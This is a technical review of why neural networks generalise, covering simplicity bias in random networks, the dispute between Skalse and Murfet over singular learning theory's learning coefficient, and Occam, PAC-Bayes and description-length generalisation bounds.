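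The complexity measure is based on a version of the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts a string into words, each a pattern that has not appeared earlier in the string, and counts them. The complexity is the number of words times log₂ of the string's length, averaged over forward and backward readings. The two constant functions receive the minimum value, log₂ 128 = 7. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, as the bound predicts.

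This measure is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on the order in which we list the inputs. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that probability also correlated with several other measures of complexity, including the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function and how often its output changes when one input bit flips. These measures agree only roughly, and the researchers leave open which best captures the regularities of real data.

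A proof exists for a much cruder measure, entropy. The entropy of a Boolean function depends only on the fraction of inputs that it maps to 1, and is low when nearly all outputs are the same. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) studies a single threshold unit without a bias term. It proves that, under mild assumptions about the random weights, every possible number of 1s in the output is equally likely. With seven input bits, the number can be anything from 0 to 127. The constant-zero function therefore has a probability of 1/128, while all the functions with exactly 64 ones have a combined probability of 1/128.

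They also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, the bias towards low entropy grows with the number of ReLU layers. However, entropy is a crude measure of complexity. The string 010101… is very simple, but it has the maximum entropy because it contains equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Even if networks are biased towards simple functions, some other property could explain why they generalise. Mingard and colleagues addressed this in the Boolean study from the start of this report by varying the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture fixed.

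Mingard and colleagues used networks with ten layers of 40 tanh units and drew the weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is proportional to σ_w. When σ_w is large, the network is in the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs receive almost unrelated labels. They prove in the supplement that, in the limit of infinite depth, such a network has a uniform P(f) and therefore no bias towards simple functions.

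Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 parameter settings for finite-depth networks at values of the weight scale σ_w from 1 to 8. The link between a function's probability and its simplicity weakened as σ_w grew, although in ReLU networks the scale made almost no difference.

They then trained networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent that picks difficult examples more often. They repeated this from 1,000 random initialisations for targets of different complexity and tested each network on the other 64 inputs.

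| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Functions it typically finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ_w = 1 | Low test error | Poor | Simpler than the target |
| σ_w = 8 | Much higher test error | Poor | More complex than the target |
| Uniform choice among functions that fit | Chance | Chance | Very complex |

The advantage of the σ_w = 1 network shrank as the targets became more complex. We would expect this if the advantage came from a preference for simple functions.

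Raising σ_w also changes how gradient descent behaves, so we cannot isolate the effect of P(f) from test error alone. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the complexity of the trained functions without using information about training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability of the functions at that level by an estimate of how likely the best of them were to fit the training data. The prediction captured the main trends for both values of σ_w, across several targets and training-set sizes. This makes it much more plausible that the difference in P(f) caused the difference in test error, at least in these small networks.

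### The bias has to keep up with the number of functions

The σ_w = 8 network was still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Yet it generalised badly, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones.

About 2^K functions have complexity K. Let P(K) be the total probability of all of them. If each one has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), then

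P(K) ∝ 2^K · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

When a = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. When a is below 1, a random draw is most likely to be complex, even though each simple function is more probable than each complex one. A forum post, *A brief note on simplicity bias*, warns that people in informal discussions often confuse the probability of each simple function with the probability of drawing any simple function.

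Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) was nearly flat at σ_w = 1 but rose steeply with complexity at σ_w = 8. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard's doctoral thesis (2025), uses a = 1 to describe the non-chaotic regime and a < 1 to describe the chaotic one. Zipf's law expresses the same balance. If we rank functions from simple to complex, one with complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so a probability proportional to 1/rank is proportional to 2^(−K).

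An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that exactly 2^K functions have complexity K, for K from 0 to 127, and that a wrong function matches each training label with probability 1/2. The right-hand column compares the prior probability of a target function of complexity 30 with the total prior probability of all the wrong functions that fit 64 training labels.

| a | P(K = 120) relative to P(K = 20) | Odds for the target after 64 labels |
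|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 130 million to 1 in favour |
| 0.8 | 1 million times larger | 3,200 to 1 in favour |
| 0.5 | 10^15 times larger | 79,000 to 1 against |
| 0 | 10^30 times larger | 2 × 10^19 to 1 against |

The bottom row is the uniform learner. For a target this simple, the cancellation does not have to be exact, since a = 0.8 still works with 64 labels. With 50 labels, however, the odds are about 5 to 1 against the target at a = 0.8, but still about 8,000 to 1 in favour at a = 1. For a target with K = 100, the odds after 64 labels are trillions to one against in every row, which matches the finding that all the learners fail on complex targets.

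The calculation treats all wrong functions alike, but many functions close to the target also fit the data and predict well. Real networks should therefore do somewhat better than these odds imply. Others have used P(f) to derive rigorous bounds on test error.

Mingard and colleagues also restricted each learner to functions below a maximum complexity. As they raised this maximum above the target's complexity, test error grew steadily for the uniform learner but barely changed for the σ_w = 1 network, so the network's bias toward simple functions already had the effect of a limit on capacity.

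### From Boolean functions to images

Direct counting works for small cases such as Boolean functions on seven inputs, but it doesn't scale. With 1,000 images and two classes, there are 2^1000 possible labellings, so random sampling will hardly ever produce the same one twice. Researchers have to estimate the probability of each labelling indirectly.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the probability and complexity of the labellings that a four-layer convolutional network gives to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They drew 250 random parameter settings, recorded the labelling each produced, and estimated its probability with a Gaussian process, which describes the random network in the limit of infinite width. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data. More probable labellings again had lower complexity.

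Mingard and colleagues repeated the σ_w experiment with tanh networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, both of which push the network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, random networks with σ_w = 2 produced complex labellings much more often than those with σ_w = 1. When they randomised a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the network with the stronger bias towards simple functions shrank.

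These results show the same pattern as the Boolean ones but are weaker evidence. Mingard and colleagues could not calculate how well functions at each complexity fit the image data, so they could not repeat the prediction that separated the prior from the training method. The networks were also small, fully connected and much less accurate than modern image classifiers. Mingard and colleagues say they want to explain why networks generalise at all, not the further gains from better architectures and tuning.

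### The bias depends on the architecture

The tanh experiments show that not every network favours simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the components that determine whether a network does. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of points in the plane, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured how much of the image consists of high frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

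| Component or change | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low complexity at any depth or weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| tanh, sine and Gaussian units | Rises sharply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | Very low for every nonlinearity |
| Layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's activity) | Removes the effect of weight size |
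| Multiplying units' outputs together | Raises complexity |
| More units per layer | None |

Almost all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions. This bias towards simplicity is stronger than in the Boolean networks, whose P(K) was flat, probably because neighbouring points on a grid are so close together that any smooth function gives them similar outputs.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference between frequencies. Its parameters are the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of sine waves. With random parameters, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice because it does not generalise. A network can therefore be trainable and have many parameters without generalising.

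A strong simplicity bias can also stop a network from generalising when the task is complex. In one task the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on their sum modulo M. A smaller M makes the label switch more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks generalised for M = 10, but for M = 7 and M = 4 they failed on new examples despite fitting the training data perfectly. Teney and colleagues got some networks with other nonlinearities to solve all three versions by tuning the size of the signals entering each unit, and the best size grew as the task became more complex. Some nonlinearities failed at every setting, so an architecture has to match more than the task's level of complexity.

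The same components affect the complexity of outputs in transformers. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from copies of GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. The sequences were much more compressible than random ones. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU units lowered the sequences' complexity, while tanh or sine units raised it.

Simple functions have more implementations in particular architectures, not in neural networks in general. Most popular components favour simple functions, and Teney and colleagues suggest that this is because people kept the designs that worked on real data. If so, the bias comes partly from human selection. This does not weaken it as an explanation of why a given ReLU network generalises, but a full explanation would include how people chose the architecture as well as the network's degeneracy.

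### Small weights and short programs

The experiments all use stand-ins for Kolmogorov complexity. A recent theorem connects networks to the real quantity, although it concerns the size of the weights and not parameter volume. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, with as much memory as they need. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ and has a bounded size. For a function f with true Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of δ², approaches

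K / log₂ K

as K grows. For a function that needs a million bits, this is about 50,000.

The proof starts by describing a network with N nonzero weights. Listing the positions of these weights takes about log₂ N bits each, or N·log₂ N bits in total, and describing their values takes much less. A network for f must therefore have at least about K / log₂ K nonzero weights. Musat shows that about this many are enough by storing a K-bit program in their positions and adding a small circuit that reads the program and runs it.

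A perfectly optimised penalty on large weights, set to the right strength, would therefore compress the training data about as well as the best short program. No one knows whether gradient descent comes close to this optimum. The theorem also does not apply to ordinary feedforward networks, because they cannot run arbitrary programs.

More importantly for degeneracy, the theorem covers only the smallest implementation of a function, while P(f) depends on all of them. Musat checks whether random weights also favour short programs and gets a partly negative answer. Suppose we draw the weights independently and let the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost no network ever produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the growing case could still favour simple programs in some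 other way.

For one class of feedforward networks, functions that can be implemented with a smaller weight norm also occupy more parameter volume. Mingard studies networks with discrete weights that correspond exactly to Boolean formulas written as an OR of several ANDs. The smallest weight norm that computes a function corresponds to the length of its shortest formula, and P(f) falls exponentially with that length. But these formulas are a much weaker language than computer programs. Parity on seven bits needs 64 ANDs, so it is complex for a network of this kind, although a single line of code computes it.

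## Is a low learning coefficient the same as simplicity?

Random sampling shows that simple functions have the most parameter volume in many small networks. The learning coefficient λ measures a closely related quantity, the rate at which the volume around a solution shrinks. Joar Skalse, who worked on the entropy result for Boolean functions, disputes the argument that solutions with a low λ must therefore compute simple functions, and that singular learning theory thus explains why networks generalise.

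### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, starts from the explanation that the theory's supporters seemed to offer. In this explanation, the posterior concentrates on solutions with low λ. These solutions use fewer effective parameters, so they compute simpler functions, which generalise better.

The free energy formula supports the claim about the posterior, but Skalse objects to the inference from low λ to simple functions. The formula holds for every model that meets its technical conditions, including models whose most degenerate solutions are complicated, so the theory can't explain by itself why neural networks generalise.

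The objection concerns limited data. With enough examples, classical generalisation guarantees already cover any learner of finite capacity that minimises its training error. A learner's inductive bias matters while many different functions still fit the data. Skalse argues that this bias comes from the prior and the parameter-function map, both of which singular learning theory abstracts away.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* replies that λ is calculated from the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map, so the theory does take the map into account. It adds that the expected excess loss of λ/n is itself a result about generalisation. Both points are correct, but they don't refute Skalse's main argument. Although the value of λ depends on the map, the theorem is the same for every map, so someone still has to work out which functions get a low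 λ in which architecture. Skalse is nearly right about the prior, which has almost no influence on λ.

### The polynomial example

Skalse illustrates the criticism with a model that has 15 parameters and computes polynomials of degree up to four. Two replies to the post quote its formula:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The coefficient of x^k is a product of k + 1 parameters. The only training point is (1, 1), which the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit. The constant is the more natural guess, but Skalse argues that the model favours the more complex x⁴ because more directions in parameter space leave that solution unchanged.

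Skalse does not calculate λ, but the calculation is short. It needs more than one input value. If every input is x = 1, the loss depends only on f(1), and since f(1) changes at a constant rate with θ₁, every solution has λ = 1/2. We can instead spread the inputs over an interval and treat each function in turn as the true one.

1. The loss is small only when all five coefficients are close to their true values. Up to constant factors, it is the sum of the five squared errors.
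2. No parameter appears in two coefficients, so with a uniform prior over a box, the integral in the free energy splits into a product of five integrals. The contributions to λ add up, and so do the contributions to m − 1.
3. A coefficient whose true value is not zero contributes 1/2 to λ and nothing to m − 1.
4. A coefficient whose true value is zero has a squared error equal to the squared product of its k + 1 parameters. It also contributes 1/2 to λ, but all k + 1 parameters tie for the smallest exponent, so it contributes k to m − 1.

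Every polynomial in the model therefore has λ = 5/2. For the constant function, the four zero coefficients give m = 1 + (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 11. For x⁴, its four zero coefficients give m = 1 + (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 7. The volume near the constant function is larger by a factor that grows like the fourth power of log(1/ε), so the simpler function is favoured in this version of the example.

If each parameter is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 and every coefficient must be within δ of its target, the constant function has about 50 times the parameter volume of x⁴ at δ = 0.01 and about 120 times at δ = 0.001.

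One reader objected that the constant solution had by far the lowest λ, because any of the other 14 parameters could change without affecting it. This overcounts, because any one of the 14 can vary from zero alone, but at most ten can vary together. Each of the four products needs one factor to stay at zero. Skalse replied that the parameters were "the wrong way around" and corrected the post.

If we reverse the order, so that the constant term is a product of five parameters and x⁴ has only one, the multiplicities swap. At δ = 0.001, x⁴ then has about 120 times the volume of the constant function. The more complex function therefore has the larger volume, as Skalse intended, but only because of the multiplicity.

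Skalse also says that the same thing would happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points, but this would need a different construction. If the example's pattern simply continued, 500,500 parameters would produce only 1,000 coefficients, and 50,000 noiseless data points at different inputs would determine all of them.

### A model in which the criticism succeeds

One parameter is enough to make λ itself favour the more complex function. Take the model

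f(x) = (1 − w³)·x⁴.

The model computes x⁴ at w = 0 and the zero function at w = 1. Near w = 0, the coefficient of x⁴ is wrong by w³, so the loss is proportional to w⁶ and λ = 1/6. Near w = 1, the coefficient changes roughly linearly with w, so the loss is quadratic and λ = 1/2.

The table compares this model with two others that compute the same functions, the multiples of x⁴. The widths are the lengths of the intervals of w in which the coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.001 of its target.

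| Model | λ of zero function | λ of x⁴ | Width for zero function | Width for x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w·x⁴ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| w³·x⁴ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.0007 |
| (1 − w³)·x⁴ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.0007 | 0.2 |

A function's learning coefficient λ therefore depends on the architecture. Skalse calls it a "type error" to say a function has a low learning coefficient without naming the architecture.

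Suppose the true function is zero and all the training inputs are so close to zero that x⁴ fits them equally well. A Bayesian learner using (1 − w³)·x⁴ with a uniform prior on w puts about 300 times as much probability within 0.001 of x⁴ as within 0.001 of the truth, and it will predict badly on larger inputs. If the training inputs are spread out, the learner finds the zero function, with an expected excess loss of 1/(2n). When the truth is x⁴, the excess is only 1/(6n). Watanabe's theorems are correct in both cases. They imply that this learner does best when the truth is x⁴, but they give no reason to expect x⁴ to be the truth.

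We could replace x⁴ in this construction with a much more complex function g, but the model's description would then have to contain g, so the model would be complex too. One reply to Skalse argues more generally that a very complex function cannot occupy a large region of a simple model's parameter space, which is essentially the simplicity-bias bound. The criticism therefore applies mainly to functions of fairly similar complexity, or to models that are themselves complicated.

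The same reply points out that the bound covers polynomials as well as neural networks, so it can't explain why networks do better. An explanation would have to show why fewer useful simple functions have tiny volumes in networks than in polynomials. Networks do still have some useful simple functions with tiny volumes. Skalse's example is copying a binary number from input to output, which takes a very short program. A fully connected network trained to do this only on odd numbers does not reliably copy even ones.

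### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet, who has worked on applying Watanabe's theory to neural networks, agreed that a model can give a complex function a lower learning coefficient (λ) than a simple one. Murfet sees no contradiction in this, because λ and Kolmogorov complexity measure different things. Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information it takes to specify a program from nothing on a universal machine, while λ measures how much it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right, within a given model.

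By the volume law, each halving of the loss tolerance requires λ more bits. In the model (1 − w³)·x⁴, that is a sixth of a bit near x⁴ and half a bit near the zero function.

Murfet also warned against reading λ as the overall size of a region. A region's total prior volume affects the free energy only through the constant term. This is a second gap between λ and the volume argument, because at any realistic tolerance the volume also depends on the constant and the multiplicity. In Skalse's polynomial model, solutions with identical λ differed in volume by a factor of 120.

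Murfet then separated two questions that people often treat as one:

- How can a model with more parameters than the BIC would allow generalise well at all?
- Why do neural networks, among all such models, generalise well in practice on natural data?

Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to explaining how such models can generalise. Three issues remain: whether the large-n limit is appropriate, how Bayesian generalisation error relates to the test error of a network trained by gradient descent, and whether conditions such as relatively finite variance hold in practice.

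Murfet said that the theory as it stood gave no deep reason why neural networks in particular succeed. The results specific to networks at that time were old calculations for tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's forthcoming formula for deep linear networks. Researchers did not understand what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset natural.

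The theory does narrow the problem. The expected loss of a single draw from the posterior is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, so we can ask why networks trained on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and the singular fluctuation ν. Murfet considers this real progress, because the link from λ and ν to the loss is far from obvious, but admits to knowing little about the answer.

Skalse's own model has 15 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have an excess loss of 7.5/n. But Skalse's model has a λ of 5/2, so a Bayesian learner using it has an excess loss of 2.5/n, the same as with a regular five-parameter model. The theory correctly explains why the ten redundant parameters don't add to the excess loss, but that doesn't make the model a good learner from a single data point.

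### What the two sides conceded

The disagreement was fairly small. Skalse replied that Murfet's account of the unanswered question was exactly the intended criticism, and added a note to the post pointing to Murfet's comment. Skalse also accepted that the theory helps explain how overparameterised models can generalise, but did not find this very mysterious. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would give some prior probability to every computable model, so having many parameters does not in itself prevent generalisation.

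Skalse called the polynomial example "definitely pathological" and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse's objection was that this correlation is an additional fact about networks and does not follow from the theory.

Murfet conceded that introductory writing about the theory did too little to prevent misunderstanding, and said he had met people who believed the theory already explained why neural networks in particular generalise. Liam Carroll defended his introduction, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, saying that its title was ambiguous but its text was careful to claim only that singular models have the capacity to generalise well. Murfet added that networks do obey Occam's razor in the sense that the free energy formula applies to them. Skalse asked whether the polynomial model would then obey it too. It would, so this sense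 of Occam's razor is too weak to explain why networks succeed.

Carroll expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably correlated in practice, and gave the example of a posterior that prefers a one-unit subnetwork to a two-unit one. Other replies gave reasons to expect this. When two neighbouring linear pieces of a ReLU network's output line up, the bend between them disappears, and the hidden bend can move along the line without changing the function. Simpler functions have more of this freedom. Each spare tanh unit similarly lowers λ. Skalse agreed that the correlation probably holds for networks but pointed out that other parametrisations can reverse it.

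One reader noted that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of universal machine, and conjectured that changing the model might likewise change λ only by a limited amount. The comparison is weak. Program lengths have no upper limit, so a fixed difference between two machines matters less as objects become more complex. But within one model that can represent the truth, λ is at most half the number of parameters, so a limited change can be as large as λ's whole range, as Skalse observed. Ranking the same two functions by λ even gives opposite orders in the models w³·x⁴ and (1 − w³)·x⁴.

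They came closer to a real disagreement over the large-n limit. Skalse considers results in this limit uninteresting for generalisation because classical theory already covers it. Murfet thinks the limit's usefulness is an empirical question and cites the toy model of superposition, where the free energy formula worked with a few hundred examples. That network had only 18 parameters, while the image classifiers in the random-label experiment had at least 20 parameters per example. A later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, warns that in high-dimensional networks the formula's error at finite data could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

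Both thought the theory was better suited to sudden changes during training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) have since used it to study grokking, in which a network switches abruptly from memorising its training data to generalising. They treat grokking as a competition between solutions with different local learning coefficients.

### What would connect λ to simplicity

To equate a low learning coefficient λ with simplicity in a particular architecture, we would first need to show that λ rises with some measure of a function's complexity. The results for tanh units and for the rank of deep linear networks do this in small or simplified cases. We would also need to check that the constants and multiplicities do not reverse this ordering of functions at the tolerance set by a realistic amount of data. Finally, the architecture's measure of complexity would have to agree with description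 length for the functions people want to learn. Some theorems link λ directly to program length, but only for specially constructed models.

Skalse argues that once we assume such a connection, we no longer need λ, because the bias of the parameter-function map towards simple functions already explains generalisation. This seems right for small Boolean networks, where researchers can count functions directly. They can't do this in larger networks, where λ could still be useful as a local measurement of how quickly volume shrinks.

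Even a perfect connection would not tell us how a network behaves on new kinds of input. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Murfet co-wrote, argues that networks with equal training loss can solve a task in qualitatively different ways and therefore generalise differently outside the training distribution. It attributes these differences to the networks' internal algorithms and concludes that researchers need to understand how the structure of the data shapes those algorithms.

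The local learning coefficient cannot replace that understanding, because it also depends on the data distribution. In Skalse's polynomial model, if every training input is x = 1, the constant function f(x) = 1 and x⁴ have the same loss and the same λ, even though they predict 1 and 16 at x = 2.

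## What can be proved about generalisation from parameter volume?

If a function takes up a large share of parameter space and fits the training data, we can prove that it probably predicts well on new data from the same source. This guarantee holds for any finite number of examples, unlike the free energy formula.

### The Occam bound

Let P(f) be the parameter volume of a function f, under a prior chosen before seeing the data. Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution and f labels them all correctly. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples, the error of f on new examples is at most

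[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

The proof has three steps:

1. A function whose true error is above e labels n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en).
2. For each function, choose the e that makes exp(−en) equal to δ·P(f). Solving for e gives the formula above.
3. The probability that any function fits the data despite having an error above its own limit is at most the sum of δ·P(f) over all functions. The volumes add up to at most one, so this sum is at most δ.

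For P(f) = 2^−100, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 and the bound is about 0.07. A uniform prior over Boolean functions on seven inputs gives every function a volume of 2^−128. With 64 independent examples, the bound is 1.43, which is useless because an error can't exceed 1. The most common function in the random ReLU networks had a volume of about 1.1%, which gives a bound of 0.12 for the same number of examples.

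Blumer and colleagues published an early version of this argument in 1987. Because the third step covers all functions at once, the bound also applies to whatever function gradient descent finds. But to calculate the bound, we need to know that function's volume, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to be large. For networks with continuous weights and numerical outputs, an exact function often has zero volume, which makes the bound infinite, as it is for irreducible tanh networks.

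### Adding up the functions that fit

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this difficulty by considering a random draw from the posterior instead of a single function. Let P(U) be the combined volume of all the functions that fit the training labels. This is the probability that a randomly initialised network gets every label right, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* uses the following version for two-class problems:

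−ln(1 − E) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1).

E is the average error of functions that fit the training data, drawn with probability proportional to their parameter volume. The table compares the resulting bounds with the measured errors of trained networks. Each network was trained on 10,000 images to distinguish the first five classes of a dataset from the rest, so guessing gives an error of about 0.5. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

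| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.023 | 0.134 | 0.031 | 0.169 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.071 | 0.175 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.320 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 0.518 |

The bounds are several times the true error on the two easier datasets and almost useless on CIFAR-10. But they rank the datasets roughly correctly, and they rise with the true error as more labels are randomised. If all 2^10,000 labellings were equally likely, P(U) would be about 10^−3010 and the bound would be 0.50, the same as guessing. The bound of 0.134 for MNIST corresponds to a P(U) of roughly 10^−620. So the network's prior gives the true labels far more volume than a uniform prior would, and the guarantee comes entirely from this difference.

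Valle-Pérez and colleagues could not measure P(U) directly, so they estimated it with a Gaussian process. They also had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples the zero-error region almost uniformly, because the theorem concerns random draws from the posterior and the measured errors come from trained networks.

### Random networks with a small teacher

We can sometimes calculate a lower limit on the volume from the network's structure. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a small network, the teacher, produced the labels, and that a wider network of the same depth, the student, learns from them. The student learns by guess and check, which means drawing its weights at random until it labels every training example correctly. The resulting weights are an exact draw from the posterior.

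Let p be the probability that a random student computes the teacher's function. They prove that the error of the chosen student is below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / e.

This is because the whole sequence of random students could be drawn before seeing the data. After about 1/p draws, one of them matches the teacher. That student fits any training set the teacher labels, so the search ends by then. The method is therefore choosing from a list of roughly 1/p functions that don't depend on the data, and the classical bound for a finite list contains the logarithm of its length.

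The same result limits the share of fitting students that generalise badly. With p = 2^−100 and n = 1,000, students with an error of 20% or more make up less than a billionth of the volume of fitting students, except on similarly rare training sets.

To find a lower bound on p, suppose that each weight takes one of Q = 16 values, including zero, with equal probability. Consider a student network without biases that has ten inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, and a teacher with five hidden units. The student computes the teacher's function if five of its units copy the teacher's weights and the other 95 have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes 50 incoming and 100 outgoing weights, so p is at least 16^−150 = 2^−600. The incoming weights of the unused units can take any of the 16 values, like the free bits at the end of a short program.

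The table gives the number of examples that guarantee an error below 10% with δ = 0.05. The last column uses the classical bound, which treats every setting of the student's weights as a separate function.

| Student's hidden units | Weights | Weights that must be right | Examples needed | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 55 | 1,640 | 1,560 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 150 | 4,270 | 30,500 |
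| 200 | 2,200 | 250 | 7,040 | 61,000 |

A wider student still needs more examples, but each unused unit adds only one weight that must be right, rather than 11. In deeper networks each unused unit adds more of these weights, because it has an outgoing weight to every unit that the next layer uses. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number falls again if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in batch normalisation, because setting the scale and bias to zero switches the whole unit off.

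They also calculate how small a teacher would have to be to explain the accuracy of real image classifiers on ImageNet. For ResNet-18, a convolutional network with a test error of about 30%, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 parameters. For the larger ResNet-50, with an error of about 25%, it could have a twentieth as many, or about 159,000 parameters. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether such teachers exist, and the theorem applies to two classes while ImageNet has 1,000.

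If a suitable teacher exists, gradient descent could generalise badly only if it favoured an exponentially small part of the parameter volume that fits the data. The theorem does not rule this out, because gradient descent is known to be biased towards certain solutions in some settings. Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when these biases might lead to solutions that generalise badly.

### Gradient descent with added noise

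One idealised form of gradient descent does come with a guarantee. Langevin dynamics follows the gradient in infinitely small steps while adding random noise to every parameter. The strength of the noise is 1/β, where β is called the inverse temperature. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, prove that at any time during training, the average gap between test error and training error is at most

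√( [βL₀ + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) ),

where L₀ is the average training loss at initialisation. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters or on how long training lasts.

The proof compares the distribution of the parameters at time t, p_t, with the initial distribution p₀. If the regularisation matches the initialisation, the noisy process has a stationary distribution p_∞ proportional to exp(−βL)·p₀, where L is the training loss. A version of the second law of thermodynamics guarantees that the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_t from p_∞ never increases. Substituting the formula for p_∞ then gives

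KL(p_t ‖ p₀) ≤ β(L₀ − L_t),

where L_t is the average training loss at time t. A PAC-Bayes theorem converts this into the bound on the gap.

This inequality also sets a minimum volume for the region that noisy training can settle into, however long it runs. If the parameters at time t all lie in a region that holds a fraction V of the initial distribution, the divergence is at least ln(1/V), so V must be at least exp(−βL₀).

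The noise has to be fairly strong for the bound to be useful. With L₀ = 0.7, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.19 for β = 1,000. For β = 10,000 the bound is 0.59, which guarantees nothing in a two-class problem. Strong noise can also raise the training error, so a small gap doesn't guarantee a small test error. On random labels, for example, a small gap means the network cannot memorise the training set. Harel and colleagues found noise levels at which the bound plus the training error was below 0.5 on a few small two-class datasets, including a version of MNIST, but the bounds were not tight.

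The proof doesn't apply to ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps and gets its noise from the choice of batches. This noise is stronger in some directions than in others and may be absent in many. Except in simple cases, there is no known formula for the resulting stationary distribution, and its divergence from the initial distribution could be infinite.

### The learning coefficient as a number of bits

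The Occam bound also works with description lengths in place of volumes. If a code fixed in advance describes a classifier in C bits, we can use 2^−C as the classifier's prior share. A 100-bit classifier then gets the same 7% bound as before. Under the minimum description length principle, which applies this idea to whole datasets, we choose the model that lets us write down the data in the fewest bits.

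A two-part code first describes a probability distribution, then encodes the data using a code suited to that distribution, with log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. The redundancy is the number of extra bits compared with a code based on the true distribution. For n data points and a regular model with d parameters, the redundancy is about (d/2) log₂ n, which is the BIC penalty in bits.

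Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that for singular models a two-part code exists with redundancy

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

which has the same form as the complexity terms in the free energy. Their code works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that every distribution in the model is within a divergence ε of one on the list.
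2. Each distribution on the list gets a codeword of log₂(1/V) bits, where V is the share of parameter space that comes within ε of it. Distributions with more volume therefore have shorter codewords.
3. They set ε proportional to 1/n. A coarser list would lengthen the data part by more than it saved, and a finer one would lengthen the codewords for no benefit.

By the volume law, log₂(1/V) is then about λ log₂ n bits. The theorem assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the model can represent. The code starts from the distribution that fits the data best, without specifying how to find it. The theorem therefore shows that a short description exists, but not that gradient descent reaches parameters that have one.

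### Compressing language models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested whether networks with a lower estimated λ are easier to compress. Quantisation, for example, compresses a network by rounding every weight to one of a small number of values. They argue that keeping the loss increase below ε should take about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter.

This argument is informal. It requires each cell of the rounding grid to have less volume than the low-loss region, but a cell can meet this condition and still extend outside the region. For example, with two parameters and the loss w₁², λ = 1/2 and the formula gives ¼ log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, but w₁ needs twice that. A grid with equal spacing in both directions then gives w₂ the same precision as w₁, even though w₂ needs none.

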